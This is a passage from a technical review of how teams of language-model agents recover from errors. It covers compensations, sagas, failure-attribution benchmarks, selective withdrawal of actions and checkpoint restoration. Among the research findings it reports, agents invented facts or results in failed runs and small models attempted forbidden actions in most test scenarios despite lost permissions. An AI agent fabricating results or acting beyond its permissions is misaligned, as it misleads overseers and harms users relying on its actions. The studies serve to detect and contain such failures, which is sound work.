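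p is hard to know. Fareed proposes estimating it from past attempts and using the pessimistic end of the estimate, since the same average success rate is much weaker evidence after two attempts than after a hundred. The calculation also assumes unlimited computing capacity. If agents share a fixed allowance of model calls, work on unchecked results takes calls away from work that is certainly needed. The paper has a single author, who tested the rule only on synthetic numbers, so the rule's limits illustrate the reasoning but have not been tried on a running team.

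### What the coordination itself costs

Khan used real models to measure the overhead of two kinds of coordination. Checking at commit lets agents read freely, but before an agent's work becomes final, the system checks whether the data it read has changed. This is close to the action ban. Locking keeps other agents away from the data until the first agent has finished, which is closer to the reading ban.

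Checking at commit used about 8% more tokens (the units of text that providers charge for) on a workload where one agent plans and another executes. On the other two workloads, the measurements showed no clear difference. Locking cost about the same as no coordination on two of the three workloads. On the third, in which three agents handle a support ticket one after another, it cost up to 1.6 times as much with GPT-4o and 2.3 times as much with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Sessions with the Claude model also took about twice as long, 21.4 seconds instead of 10.5.

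Checking at commit adds more overhead when agents conflict often. In a further test with GPT-4o mini, Khan found that each rejected commit led to only about one repeated generation. Overhead stayed below 15% as long as no more than about one commit in seven failed. This is consistent with the break-even formula's assumption that waste grows in proportion to the chance of an error.

These figures leave out the largest overhead of holding actions back, which is checking the content of earlier work. Both methods test only whether data has changed since an agent read it, so neither would detect that R had misread an unchanged quotation. If the content check resembles the checks in Sherlock, it can add many times more overhead than the coordination.

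## The case for leaving finished work and correcting it afterwards

A team can hold back a payment for half an hour, but not a job that runs for weeks through the systems of several companies. A trade fair organiser has to book the hall before selling the first stand, so the booking can't be held until every later step has passed a check. The organiser also can't return the whole job to a checkpoint, because the hall, the printer and the exhibitors keep their own records. Some designers therefore let each step take full effect at once. If a step later turns out to be wrong, they offset it with a compensation, a new action such as a refund for a payment or a cancellation for a booking.

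### Sagas

Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *Sagas*, gave this approach its standard form. Their problem was long database transactions, which hold on to data for so long that shorter ones have to wait. They proposed splitting a long transaction, where possible, into a sequence of short ones, which they called a saga. Each short transaction T commits as soon as it finishes, so other work can run in between, and each has a compensating transaction C. If the fourth of five steps fails, the database runs

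T₁, T₂, T₃, C₃, C₂, C₁

The database guarantees that either every step completes or the compensations amend what the saga has done so far. This is weaker than a rollback, because other transactions can use the result of T₁ before the saga ends, and C₁ does not undo what they did with it.

The guarantee also covers only sagas that stop before finishing. As with Atomix, a purchase that completed every step would pass even if it used R's wrong price, so someone would have to notice the error and start the compensations.

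### Guesses and apologies

In *Building on Quicksand*, Helland and Campbell (2009) argue that businesses have always left finished work in place and corrected it afterwards. A single transaction across many machines is fragile, and companies rarely use one in live systems, particularly when the machines belong to different organisations. Each machine therefore acts on what it has recorded so far, which may be out of date. Helland and Campbell call this record a memory, any action based on it a guess, and the repair of a wrong guess an apology.

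In one of their examples, a customer with $1,000 in the bank pays in a $100 cheque, and the bank raises his balance to $1,100 at once. When the cheque bounces, the bank deducts the $100 and a $30 fee. It leaves the deposit on record, just as it corrects an error in March's statement with an entry in April's. If the customer has already spent the $1,100, his account is overdrawn. The bank accepts this risk for customers in good standing and puts a hold on the money for others.

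Helland and Campbell recommend guessing only some of the time. In another of their examples, a bank clears cheques below $10,000 on local information and consults every copy of the account for larger ones. But they point out that apologies will sometimes be needed however much a system checks. A shop may know for certain that it has one copy of a book and sell it, and then a forklift may run over the book in the warehouse.

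In their examples, later information contradicts a wrong guess and so reveals it. No second record of the price would arrive on its own to contradict R's, so the apology might never start.

### SagaLLM

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) applies sagas to teams of language-model agents. People first agree on a plan, and a language model then writes the software that carries it out. The main example is a trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne that requires five bookings: a flight, a hotel, a train, another hotel and the flight home. SagaLLM adds three safeguards.

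- **Compensations.** Each step gets a second agent that can offset it, for instance by cancelling a hotel room and restoring the budget.
- **Checks.** A separate validation agent inspects each result before the system commits it, and each message before another agent receives it. It checks, for example, that the total stays under $5,000 and that the hotels cover every night.
- **Dependency records.** A graph records which step depends on which and under what condition. After a failure, the system follows the graph to the smallest set of affected steps and compensates those in reverse order.

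The experiments tested planning rather than compensation. In March 2025, Chang and Geng gave four problems from REALM, a benchmark for planning by teams of agents, to Claude 3.7, DeepSeek R1, GPT-4o and o1. In one problem, a family has to be home for dinner at 6 p.m., but the father's flight is delayed by three hours. Claude 3.7's revised plan broke four stated conditions. It left the oven unattended, allowed 30 minutes for an hour's drive and 90 minutes for two hours of cooking, and moved dinner to 6:30.

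In another problem, an accident at 1 p.m. triples travel times around an airport while a driver is bringing wedding guests from it. Claude 3.7 noted the accident but did not change the driving time. DeepSeek R1 sent the driver to the airport at 1 p.m., although he had already been there at 12:40. GPT-4o made similar mistakes, and only o1 produced a workable schedule. DeepSeek R1's error is the most worrying for compensation, because a model that loses track of what has already happened might cancel a booking it never made or overlook one it did make. SagaLLM guards against this by keeping finished actions in a log that replanning cannot change.

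How much SagaLLM helps is unclear. Chang and Geng compare it with the plain models using words such as "always" and "guaranteed" but give no success rates. They also claim that only SagaLLM handled the accident correctly, but o1's schedule got everyone to the wedding on time.

### Robust Agent Compensation

Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)*, keep the compensations but give the model a smaller part in recovery. As a failed task drags on, the conversation fills with errors and retries, and the model becomes more likely to make a mistake. They also object that SagaLLM relies on a model to write the code, choose the compensating call and find its inputs, and the model can invent any of these. Because an agent decides its steps as it goes, developers can't easily write the recovery code either, so RAC works from a log.

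1. A small program intercepts every tool call and records its inputs, its result and any error.
2. If a call fails, RAC tries again when the error looks temporary. It then asks a model whether another tool could do the job.
3. If neither works, RAC uses the log to reconstruct which calls the agent made, and sorts them so that each call comes before the ones it depended on.
4. RAC finds the compensating tool for each call and takes its inputs from the log. To offset a flight booking, it calls the cancellation tool with the confirmation number that the booking returned.
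5. RAC adds a report to the agent's context, and the agent carries on from there.

A developer can list the pairs of tools in advance, or a tool's maker can name its counterpart in the tool's description. RAC uses a model to identify the counterpart only if it finds neither.

Perera and colleagues ran each problem three times with Gemini 2.5 Flash. On simulated customer service, RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97 to 100% of cases, but handing a customer over to a human could count as success. In the telecom cases, RAC completed 99% of the tasks and SagaLLM 2%, although RAC used more tokens. On the REALM problems, SagaLLM used far more resources. It used 250,000 tokens and 646 seconds on the basic wedding problem, compared with 10,000 tokens and 15 seconds for RAC. On the basic dinner problem, SagaLLM ran 137 compensations and RAC ran none.

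The researchers also wrote three tasks with failures that the instructions did not mention. The table shows successes out of three, including a repeat with the stronger GPT-5.4.

| Task | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery instructions | SagaLLM | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A machine breaks down briefly | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| A machine breaks down for good | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
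| | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| The last of three flight bookings fails | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last task is the closest to a real saga, because the agent has to cancel two bookings that had succeeded. RAC did best with the weaker model, but no method completed the task with the stronger one. Three runs per cell are too few to explain why. Chang and Geng's published SagaLLM code did not run, so the SagaLLM figures come from a version that Perera and colleagues repaired. In most of these tests RAC used a model to find the compensating calls, so the results are better evidence for the log and the fixed procedure than for listing the pairs by hand.

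RAC has two limits that matter for a cascade. It rolls back everything in the log, so it would also cancel P's warehouse booking, even though that booking was sound. And if it can't find a compensating tool, it treats the original call as having no side effects, because otherwise it would raise an error over harmless commands such as printing a line. If nobody had supplied a refund tool, RAC would therefore not reverse B's payment.

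### The order of compensations across agents

Reverse order is easy to define for one agent, whose log lists its steps in sequence. With several agents, some steps may have no set order. Suppose the error in the running example stays hidden until minute 30. After paying the supplier, B sends the order number to the logistics agent L, which hires a van, and to another agent, S, which insures the goods. The van and the insurance both depend on the order, so L and S should cancel them before B cancels the order. Otherwise a van may turn up for goods that nobody is sending. L and S never exchanged a message, so they can cancel in either order. The rule requires only that Cⱼ come before Cᵢ if step j depends on step i.

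One way to settle the rest is to keep a single list of actions for the whole team. *POLAR* (2026) describes STRATUS, a system in which one undo agent keeps a stack of all executed actions. This is simple, but it forces unrelated compensations to wait for each other. If the insurer takes a day to reply, the deadline for cancelling the van for free may pass. L and S could instead cancel at the same time, provided the record of dependencies is complete. If S had taken the van's registration number from a shared file for the policy, the order of the cancellations might matter, and a log of messages would not show that dependency.

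RAC keeps a separate log for each agent, which creates a different problem. Rolling back B's work would cancel the order but leave the van as it is, and because L's calls all succeeded, nothing would start a rollback of L's work. B has to tell L, much as a process in Time Warp sends an anti-message, but L has to respond with a new action in the world. *A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (2026) likewise warns that when agents' actions interleave, compensating one agent's work may require coordination with the others.

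Some compensations work in any order. Helland and Campbell describe databases that record a change as "subtract $10" instead of storing the old and new values. Suppose a budget starts at $1,000, B spends $400 and another agent, D, spends $150, which leaves $450. Undoing B's purchase by restoring the original $1,000 would also erase D's spending. Adding $400 gives $850, which is right whoever spent first. But this works only if nobody reads the figure in between. If D saw $600 and chose a cheaper supplier because of it, adding $400 corrects the budget but not D's choice. Agents read shared figures all the time, so a compensation will often correct the total but leave in place a decision based on the earlier figure.

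### A refund that arrives too late

A compensation can also mislead agents that were not involved in the original error. In the next example, the team has $500 in the bank and a shared budget sheet that D consults before spending. B discovers that its order was a mistake, cancels it and tells the team the money is available again.

| Time | Event | Budget sheet | Bank account |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minute 18 | B pays the supplier $400 | $100 | $100 |
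| Minute 21 | B cancels the order and adds $400 to the sheet | $500 | $100 |
| Minute 23 | D pays $480 for advertising | $20 | −$380 |
| Day 3 | The supplier refunds $400 minus a $40 fee | $20 | −$20 |

B ran the correct compensation, and D stayed within the budget it saw. The account is still overdrawn for three days, and it stays $20 short even after the refund. If the supplier refuses the refund, D's payment becomes an orphaned action, because the cancellation that justified it has failed. Offsetting that payment would mean cancelling the advertising, which may incur a fee, and other agents may have already acted on the advertising. A domino effect can go back no further than the start of the work, but compensations are new actions, and the method doesn't limit how many may follow.

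The bank's treatment of cheques suggests a remedy. The sheet could list the $400 as expected but not yet available, just as Helland and Campbell's ticket sellers mark a seat as "purchase pending". An agent would then have to assume the worst about every pending entry before spending. D would see $100 available and wait. This is the action ban from the previous section, applied to the compensation instead of the original work.

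Whoever runs the compensation also needs permission to do so. In *Agent libOS* (2026), a runtime for agents, a compensation would count as a new operation that needs its own authorisation. B's permission to pay suppliers might not cover cancelling orders, or might have expired by the time anyone finds the error. Bhatia and Neuman (2026), in *Protecting the System, Stranding the User*, add that a compensation written into one company's plan does not reach another company's agent, which receives only a token, a digital permission for its part of the job. They propose writing the compensation into the token, but have not implemented this and leave open who would be legally responsible for carrying the compensation out.

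The team also needs to know which actions to offset. Ding and colleagues recommend linking every external effect to the records that justified it, so that the team can trace a bad record to a limited list of effects. Current systems are far from this, since only 27 of the 435 works in their survey offered any rollback mechanism.

### When an acceptable state is enough

The main objection to compensation is that it doesn't restore the original state. In a preprint version of the SagaLLM paper, Chang and Geng promise a "coherently compensated return to the original state", but they compensate for a flight by cancelling it "with applicable fees". In the refund example, the team has lost $40, and D has bought advertising because it was counting on money that had not arrived.

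The usual reply is that nobody needs the original state. According to Perera and colleagues, Unruh and colleagues argued in 2005 that many agent systems cannot achieve strictly consistent recovery and should aim for an acceptable state instead. This argument is convincing when units are interchangeable, as with money or standard hotel rooms, and when the other party expects cancellations and has a price for them. It is also stronger if few agents saw the intermediate state, or if the team can notify those that did.

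The objection holds when the item is unique, when other agents have made choices they will not revisit, or when no action can compensate for the effect. It also holds when the resulting state is acceptable to the system but not to the user. In Bhatia and Neuman's example, an assistant pays a deposit on a flat, and the letting agency's agent then demands the user's full bank history. A security program stops the process, as it should, but the user loses the deposit. A person might have negotiated, or handed over the documents to save the deposit.

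For a single action, the choice between correcting and holding depends on what a correction costs. Let p be the chance that the action is wrong and that a hold would have caught it, a the average cost of correcting it, and d the cost of the delay. Acting at once is cheaper on average if

p·a < d

Suppose the supplier refuses one refund in ten and otherwise keeps $40 of the $400. Then a is 0.9 × $40 + 0.1 × $400 = $76. If p is 5%, B should pay at once whenever the delay would cost more than $3.80. If the supplier never gave refunds, that threshold would be $20.

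These limits are too low if *a* excludes costs to other people. Bhatia and Neuman suspect that cheap compensation will tempt developers to weaken the checks that come before an action, because others bear much of the cost of each reversal. They propose that every compensation should count against the agent that made it necessary. They have not measured the effect, but SagaLLM made 137 compensations on a dinner plan, and in a live system each could have been a cancelled booking that a hotel or airline had to handle.

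## Can a system tell where the error began and who relied on it?

All four approaches require knowing the step where an error entered and which agents relied on it. In the running example, someone at minute 20 simply knew that R had misread the quotation at minute 11. In practice, people are more likely to notice a symptom, such as a supplier's complaint about the amount B paid, and have to trace the error back from there.

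To undo work, a team needs to know the step where the error began, so it knows how far to go back, and which agents relied on the error, so it knows whom to include. Even if actions are held in a queue and a check rejects B's payment there, the team still has to find out which earlier work to redo and which other queued actions rest on the same mistake. Compensation depends least on knowing the origin, because B can ask for a refund without knowing why the amount was wrong. But R and P would still have the wrong price in their conversations, and nobody would look for other actions that came from it.

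### What a wrong guess costs

Suppose each agent keeps a log that lets it return to its state just before a bad message. The table shows what happens if the team blames three different steps.

| Step the team blames | R loses | P loses | B loses | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R's shortlist, minute 4 | 16 min | 15 min | 3 min | Wrong price gone, 15 minutes of sound work lost with it |
| R's misreading, minute 11 | 9 min | 7 min | 3 min | Wrong price gone |
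| P's instruction, minute 16 | 0 min | 4 min | 3 min | R and P still have the wrong price |

If the team blames P's instruction, P resumes with the wrong price still in its conversation and will probably send the same instruction again. B may then pay a second time. Going back too far would lose only fifteen minutes, so it is usually the better choice when the source of the error is uncertain.

### Naming the agent and naming the step

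*Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin et al., 2025) introduced Who&When, the first benchmark for tracing a failure to an agent and a step. It contains 184 failed runs from 127 multi-agent systems. For each run, people marked the agent responsible and the decisive step, which is the earliest step whose correction would have turned the failure into a success. Language models then read the logs and tried to identify both. The best method identified the right agent in 53.5% of cases and the right step in 14.2%. On hand-designed systems, it found the right step in only 8.77% of cases. Half of those runs have more than 32 steps, and a random guess among 32 steps would be right about 3% of the time.

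*A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (2026) points out that a model can blame the right agent but name the wrong step, because an agent usually acts several times in a run. Knowing only which agent was at fault is not much use for a rollback. If the team knew only that R was at fault, R would have to return to minute 0, P to just before the shortlist arrived at minute 5, and B to just before minute 17. They would lose a total of 38 minutes, twice as much as necessary.

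Wrong guesses can also be far off. *Who Broke the System?* (2026) measured the distance between the guessed and labelled steps, using a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. On automatically generated systems, most guesses fell within five steps, but on hand-built systems, many missed by more than 30. *Error-Propagation Modeling for Failure Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) reports the best step accuracy among the methods it compares on Who&When, but accuracy by step is still much lower than by agent.

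The labels are part of the problem. Zhang and colleagues' annotators were unsure about some cases. Wang and colleagues, in their study of 95 failed multi-agent runs, also scanned the raw Who&When logs and found that 26 of the 58 hand-built runs had crashed when the model provider's content filter rejected a request. In 25 of them, the surrounding software then printed a final answer that no agent had written. Of these 25 failures, 21 are labelled as the fault of an agent other than the orchestrator, so a method that correctly blamed the crash would score lower.

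### Planted errors and natural ones

Researchers can avoid doubtful labels by planting the error themselves. *ReCast* (2026) describes the largest benchmark of this kind, Who&When Pro, which has 12,326 failed runs. For each one, its makers inserted a single error into a successful run and kept the result only if the run then failed, so they know which step was at fault.

But a planted error may be easier to spot than a natural one. Xu and Gao (2026), in *Auditing Failure Attribution*, examined 311 of these runs, in which a single agent plays a text game. A simple classifier that counted the words in each step, without seeing the rest of the run, found the planted error in all 311. Models trained on the labels also scored almost 100%. The agent's written reasoning stopped at the error in these runs. When Xu and Gao filled in plausible reasoning for the later steps, the trained models' scores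 fell by 31 to 99 percentage points, while the scores of models not trained on the labels fell by at most nine.

Xu and Gao also looked at AFTraj, which mixes planted errors with natural failures and reveals each run one turn at a time, and at Aegis, in which a model must name every faulty agent in a conversation. The table lists their results beside those of Zhang and colleagues.

| Test | What the model had to name | Model | Correct |
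|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When, 184 failures | Agent | Best method in 2025 | 53.5% |
| Who&When, 184 failures | Step | Best method in 2025 | 14.2% |
| Who&When Pro, 311 planted errors | Step | GPT-4.1 | 58.8% |
| | | Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.2% |
| | | o3 | 56.3% |
| AFTraj, 108 planted errors | Step | GPT-4.1 | 48.1% |
| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 63.9% |
| AFTraj, 55 natural failures | Step | GPT-4.1 | 54.5% |
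| | | DeepSeek V4 Pro | 54.5% |
| Aegis, 600 conversations | Exact set of faulty agents | GPT-4.1 | 20.7% |

The best of these results for natural failures is 30 correct steps out of 55, or about 55%. That is much better than 14.2%, but the two tests use different runs, and the faulty step in AFTraj's runs seems fairly easy to guess. A rule that always blamed the fourth turn was right in 26% of all AFTraj failures. The Claude model is newer than GPT-4.1 but did no better on the planted errors, so a stronger model may not be enough.

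In the Aegis results, GPT-4.1 scored 50.0% on micro-F1, a common measure that gives partial credit, and a rule that blamed every agent scored 49.2%. By that measure, a team could skip the diagnosis and roll back every agent.

### Several errors in one run

Most of these tests assume a single error, but Wang and colleagues found a second, independent fault that contributed to the failure in 34 of their 95 runs. In eight of those 34 runs, the second fault was in the surrounding software. If the team rolls back to just before the later of two faults, the earlier one remains.

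Errors can also cause one another. Hou, Pitre and colleagues (2026), in *EDGE*, try to use these links to find more errors. They start with runs in which people have marked several errors by type, and draw an arrow from type A to type B if A usually comes first and B is more common in runs that contain A. They then test some arrows by rewriting the step that contains A, letting a model continue from there, and checking whether B disappears. In one case, correcting a formatting error reduced later failures to keep track of the context. Finally, a model lists the errors in a new run, then looks again for any that the arrows suggest it missed.

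This helps a model identify which types of error occurred much more than where they occurred. Hou and colleagues scored the types and locations of errors, but not which agents were responsible. With Gemini 2.5 Pro, the strongest of the eight models in the main comparison, the score for types (F1, which balances missed errors against false alarms) rose from 33.5% to 42.1% on question-answering runs. The share of errors with both the right type and the right location rose only from 13.7% to 15.3% on those runs, and from 1.4% to 2.0% on long software runs. Each figure comes from a single run, and the researchers acknowledge that arrows between types reveal little about locations.

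Their test of the arrows also keeps every tool result as it was in the original run. That is a serious restriction for a team like R, P and B, because with the right price P might have asked about another supplier, and the log would not contain the answer.

### Changing one step and running the rest again

A more direct way to test a suspected step is to correct it, redo everything after it and see whether the run now succeeds. *CausalFlow* (Bonagiri, Borkar and colleagues, 2026) did this for single agents on four sets of tasks. For each step of a failed run, a model proposes up to three small corrections, and the step counts as responsible if at least one of them turns the failure into a success. The method repaired 555 of 1,299 failed runs (42.7%), at roughly 5 to 15 cents per repair.

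CausalFlow repaired 201 of 488 failures on the programming tasks, the only ones where the system ran the corrected program to test the outcome. For mathematics and web research, a model predicted whether the corrected run would succeed. The prompts that asked for corrections also contained the right answer, with an instruction not to copy it. Without the answer, the success rate per correction fell from 63% to 41% on one of the two research tasks and from 65% to 59% on the other, although it rose slightly for programming. In practice the right answer may not be available. For example, a team looking for the cause of a wrong payment may not know the right amount yet.

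Bonagiri and colleagues had no human labels, so they could not measure accuracy by step. They report instead that 68 to 84% of the steps they flagged had a correction that passed validation. But a step can pass this test without being the place where the error entered. In the running example, correcting R's misreading would prevent the wrong payment, but so would changing P's instruction to "check the price first". Rewriting R's plan at minute 10 so that R reads every quotation twice would also work, although nothing was wrong with the plan.

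Their own data suggest that this happens often. In a side test on 100 mathematics runs, with five proposed corrections per step, at least two corrections worked at 615 steps, or about six per run. Bonagiri and colleagues describe most failures as localized in one to three steps, which is hard to reconcile with this figure. The method seems better at finding a place where a correction would help than at finding where the error began. Using it on B would also require a safe copy of the outside world, because repeating B's steps would repeat the payment.

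### Where errors enter

Even a perfect score on Who&When might not identify the right point for a rollback. Wang and colleagues looked for the earliest point at which something went wrong and stayed wrong, and compared it with the human label in 88 runs. The two matched in 40 runs, while the error had entered earlier in 37, by a median of three steps, and later in 11. In the 37 runs, the plan or the list of known facts usually contained the wrong assumption before an agent acted on it at the labelled step. Restoring an agent to just before that step would leave the assumption in place.

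If Wang and colleagues are right about where the errors began, a rollback to the labelled step would not have gone back far enough in 42% of these 88 runs. Going back three more steps would have reduced that to at most 18 runs, or 20%. These figures compare a model's annotations with human labels, and neither is certain, but they give a rough idea of how large a safety margin should be.

Some recent methods allow a margin of error. *DeFA* (2026) also counts guesses that fall within one or three steps of the label. *RecordRoute* (2026) mentions a technique that returns a range of steps with a calibrated chance of containing the error. A team could roll back to the start of that range. The range would have to be short to be useful, but on long hand-built runs it might cover most of the log.

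Wang and colleagues also judged which safeguards would have both detected each error and been able to act on the affected state. A run can appear in several rows.

| Safeguard | Runs it would have reached, out of 95 |
|---|---|
| An independent judge that reads the evidence the agents ignored | 70 |
| A description of the task, fixed at the start, that the work must match | 64 |
| Checking beliefs against the environment again before acting | 41 |
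| A rule that stops runs that are going nowhere | 38 |
| A record of the source of every stored fact | 36 |
| Saving and restoring checkpoints | 1 |

Checkpoints score so low because a saved copy only helps once something else has found the error. The record of sources was the most direct safeguard in 20 runs, more often than any other, mainly because agents had invented a fact or a result in 25 runs. These are a language model's judgments about what would have worked, and nobody re-ran the agents with the safeguards in place.

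### Who relied on the error

Even a complete record of dependencies shows only what an agent read or cited, not whether it affected the agent's decision. The best evidence on reliance comes from Khan's experiments. In cases where an agent had read a value that another agent later changed, Khan replaced the old value with the new one, kept the rest of the first agent's input the same, and asked the model again. If the decision changed, the agent had relied on the value.

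| Agent and task | Decision changed | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Editor, writes a definition | 0 of 100 | 0 to 3.6% |
| Engineer, resolves a support ticket | 18 of 33 (55%) | 36 to 72% |
| Reviewer, assesses a document | 43 of 43 (100%) | 92 to 100% |
| Triage agent, sets one of three priorities | 150 of 200 (75%) | 68 to 81% |

The editor did not need the document it had read, while the reviewer's job was to assess it. The engineer also had the ticket, which was enough to decide about half the cases without the missing priority. In the triage task, which Khan built for the purpose, the decision usually changed only when the old and new values were on opposite sides of a boundary between priorities.

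In the first three rows, a language model judged whether the new text amounted to a different decision. Khan checked 60 of these judgments by hand, without seeing the model's answer, and agreed with 59. A more serious limit is that in all these cases the agent had first read an empty field, because the other agent had not yet written anything. R's wrong price is different because it is a plausible number, which gives P no reason to doubt it. Only the triage test replaced one real value with another.

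Khan also doesn't report how often a decision changed when the model saw the same input twice. Some of the engineer's 18 changes may have been due to chance, although the editor's 100 unchanged decisions suggest that chance played little part there.

The editor and the reviewer worked on the same documents, and a decision changed in only 43 of their 143 combined cases. A rule that undid all dependents would have discarded the other 100 pieces of work unnecessarily. Khan suggests estimating reliance from an agent's role and undoing its work only if the estimate exceeds a threshold. In the earlier example of a wrong $400 payment, that threshold was 0.5%, but the editor's 100 unchanged decisions show only that its rate of reliance is probably below 3.6%. Showing that the rate is below 0.5% would take about 740 unchanged decisions in a row. On the present evidence, leaving the editor's work alone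 is safe only if a missed dependent costs less than about 28 times as much as redoing the work.

When an error comes to light, a team could instead run Khan's test on each receiver, which here would mean asking P again, with the right price, whether it would still choose the supplier. This takes one extra model call per decision, usually far less than redoing the work, but the team would have to repeat it for everything P did later with the price still in its conversation. The team must also have already found the wrong value, so a mistake about the origin carries over into the test of reliance.

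### Which approach the findings favour

The weak results on finding the step where an error began are a reason to hold actions back until each piece of work has passed a check. If R's own work fails its check, nobody has to search for the origin. Wang and colleagues' estimate that an independent judge would have reached 70 of 95 errors also supports this, though judging a finished run is easier than judging one in progress.

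For errors that get past the checks, the same results favour undoing all dependents from a point some steps before the suspected origin. This needs only an approximate origin and a complete list of who received what, but Khan's results show that it can waste a lot of sound work. Undoing only the work that lost its support would save most of the sound work, but it requires identifying the right source and knowing accurately who relied on it. It therefore seems best suited to cases where the source is certain, such as a retracted paper or a revoked key.

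Compensation depends least on where the error began, but Wang and colleagues' failed runs provide almost no evidence about compensation, because in 92 of the 95 no action touched a shared or outside system.

An experiment could settle much of this by giving teams of agents long tasks with a simulated bank and mail service, and logging every message, read, model output and tool result. It should use errors that the agents make themselves, because planted ones leave clues. Researchers would find each error's origin by correcting suspected steps, rerunning the whole team, and choosing the earliest step at which something was actually wrong. They would then repeat every receiver's decisions several times with the error removed and several times with nothing changed. The difference in how often decisions changed between the two sets of runs would measure reliance, without counting changes due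 to chance.

They could then apply all four approaches to the same runs, once using the true record of where the error began and who relied on it, and once using a model's guesses. For each, they would count the sound work lost, the misled work left standing and the wrong payments made. If narrow undoing did best with the true record but worse than the broad rule with the guesses, improving diagnosis would help more than improving rollback. If holding actions back did best in both cases, teams could spend less effort on finding origins.

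## Do agents withdraw and redo work correctly after a rollback?

After agents learn where an error began and which of them relied on it, they still have to stop actions that are no longer justified, return to mutually consistent states, and redo the work without repeating the mistake.

### Withdrawing planned actions

Suppose someone catches R's misreading at minute 17, when B has a payment ready and P is about to book a delivery slot. B should suspend the payment until R sends the right price, and P should go ahead with the booking. In *NAQD Env*, Abouzahra (2026) calls this selective withdrawal and tests whether language models can do it. The task is truth maintenance, with a language model instead of a program following the links.

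Each test scenario contains several prepared actions and a list of the conditions each one depends on. Events such as corrected evidence, a revoked permission or an order to stop then arrive step by step. At every step, the model gives each action one of eight labels: proceed, verify first, ask permission, escalate, carry out a safe part, decline, withdraw or resume. A fixed program works out the correct label from the same list of conditions.

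The model should withdraw an action that has lost its only support and keep one that still has other support. If a valid repair restores the lost support, the model should resume the action unless something else, such as a stop order, still blocks it. Harder scenarios involve chains of evidence or permissions that one agent has passed to another.

Abouzahra tested three open models from 2024, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on 350 scenarios. He ran each model on each scenario with three versions of the instructions, for 3,150 runs in total. No model caught more than 6% of the required withdrawals in any of the three groups of scenarios. The next table adds up the results from the three groups for one version of the instructions.

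| Model | Required withdrawals made, of 754 | Sound actions withdrawn | Scenarios with a forbidden attempt, of 350 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, 3 billion | 33 (4%) | 39 | 313 (89%) |
| Qwen2.5, 7 billion | 26 (3%) | 5 | 149 (43%) |
| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 0 | 0 | 311 (89%) |

The smallest model withdrew more sound actions than faulty ones. The larger Qwen model made far fewer forbidden attempts, mainly because it often chose to verify or decline, so it also completed less useful work. All three models kept all 34 actions that had a second basis, but this is weak evidence because they hardly withdrew anything. When one agent lost a permission, the models almost never withdrew the actions of agents that had received their permission from it. Extra instructions with a step-by-step checklist made no consistent difference.

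Only one of the 3,150 runs matched all the correct answers. This is a strict measure, because a single wrong label or unreported forged permission fails the whole run. On average, 45 to 63% of the labels were correct. No model resumed an action correctly, but a model can only resume an action it has withdrawn, and the three models had a total of ten opportunities to do so in the runs in the table.

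Abouzahra also fine-tuned the smallest model, training it further on about 12,300 example decisions from 3,000 practice scenarios. It then made 63 to 86% of the required withdrawals in the three groups, up from 3 to 5%, but still attempted a forbidden action in 30 to 53% of scenarios. A second version, trained without added examples of actions that had another source of support, wrongly withdrew 26 of the 34 such actions. The missing examples are a likely cause, but this is not proven because there was only one trained model of each kind.

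The training also removed the model's ability to report forged permissions. Before training, it reported 202 of 284, though with many false alarms. Afterwards, both trained versions reported none. *Learning When to Withdraw* (2026), a follow-up on fine-tuning, warns that a model may not follow a rule after such training even if it can explain the rule plausibly.

The 6% figure probably understates what current models can do, because Abouzahra tested small models and no frontier models, and limited their answers to 384 tokens per step. But the test was easier than real work in other ways. The models received a complete and correct list of dependencies, which a real team rarely has, and they could trust the information about which events were genuine. They also only had to label actions, not carry them out.

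Evidence on stronger models is less direct. The agents in Lyu and colleagues' trials rarely misjudged whether a change affected their work, but each received a notice naming the change. Agents have more trouble when nobody points out the consequences. *STALE* (Chao, Bai and colleagues, 2026) contains 400 scenarios in which a new fact makes an earlier one outdated, with up to 150,000 tokens of conversation. Models often accepted the old fact when a user's question assumed it, and struggled to recognise that a change in one part of the user's life should invalidate related memories. *When Memory Updates but Behavior Does Not* (2026) tested a step that repairs the agent's draft reply after such a change. The step raised the score on STALE from 0.686 to 0.736 under strict marking, but did not improve results on a harder set.

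A program outside the model can at least stop the actions that a model fails to withdraw. Abouzahra's gate blocked every forbidden action, although the models proposed just as many as they did without it. The gate used the same complete list of dependencies as the answer key, but it would miss any dependency that nobody had recorded.

### Restoring states that fit together

Before agents can redo their work, the software has to restore them correctly. In *Safe to Resume?*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in five systems that save and restore agents. They ran 347 tasks from two benchmarks in each system, for 1,735 runs. After each run, they restored a randomly chosen checkpoint with the system's own method and repeated the steps that followed it.

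In 489 runs (28%), the restored parts contradicted each other. Suppose an agent fixes a bug in a program, runs the tests and notes that they passed. If the system then restores the files to their state before the fix but leaves the note in the conversation, the agent may release the faulty program as tested. The test result is now an orphan message within a single agent, because the conversation has received it but the files are back to their state before the tests ran. Wu and colleagues also make this comparison, treating the conversation and the files as separate processes in Chandy and Lamport's model.

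All 489 contradictions occurred in Hermes and Cline, the two systems that save project files separately from the conversation. The table shows how often each problem occurred, as a share of each system's 347 runs.

| | LangGraph | CrewAI | Hermes | Cline | E2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| What the system saves | Conversation and progress | Conversation and progress | Project files | Project files | Whole sandbox, including running programs |
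| State that mattered was not restored | 86% | 95% | 73% | 82% | 0% |
| Restored parts contradicted each other | 0% | 0% | 69% | 72% | 0% |
| Re-running gave a different result that mattered | 66% | 80% | 63% | 79% | 50% |

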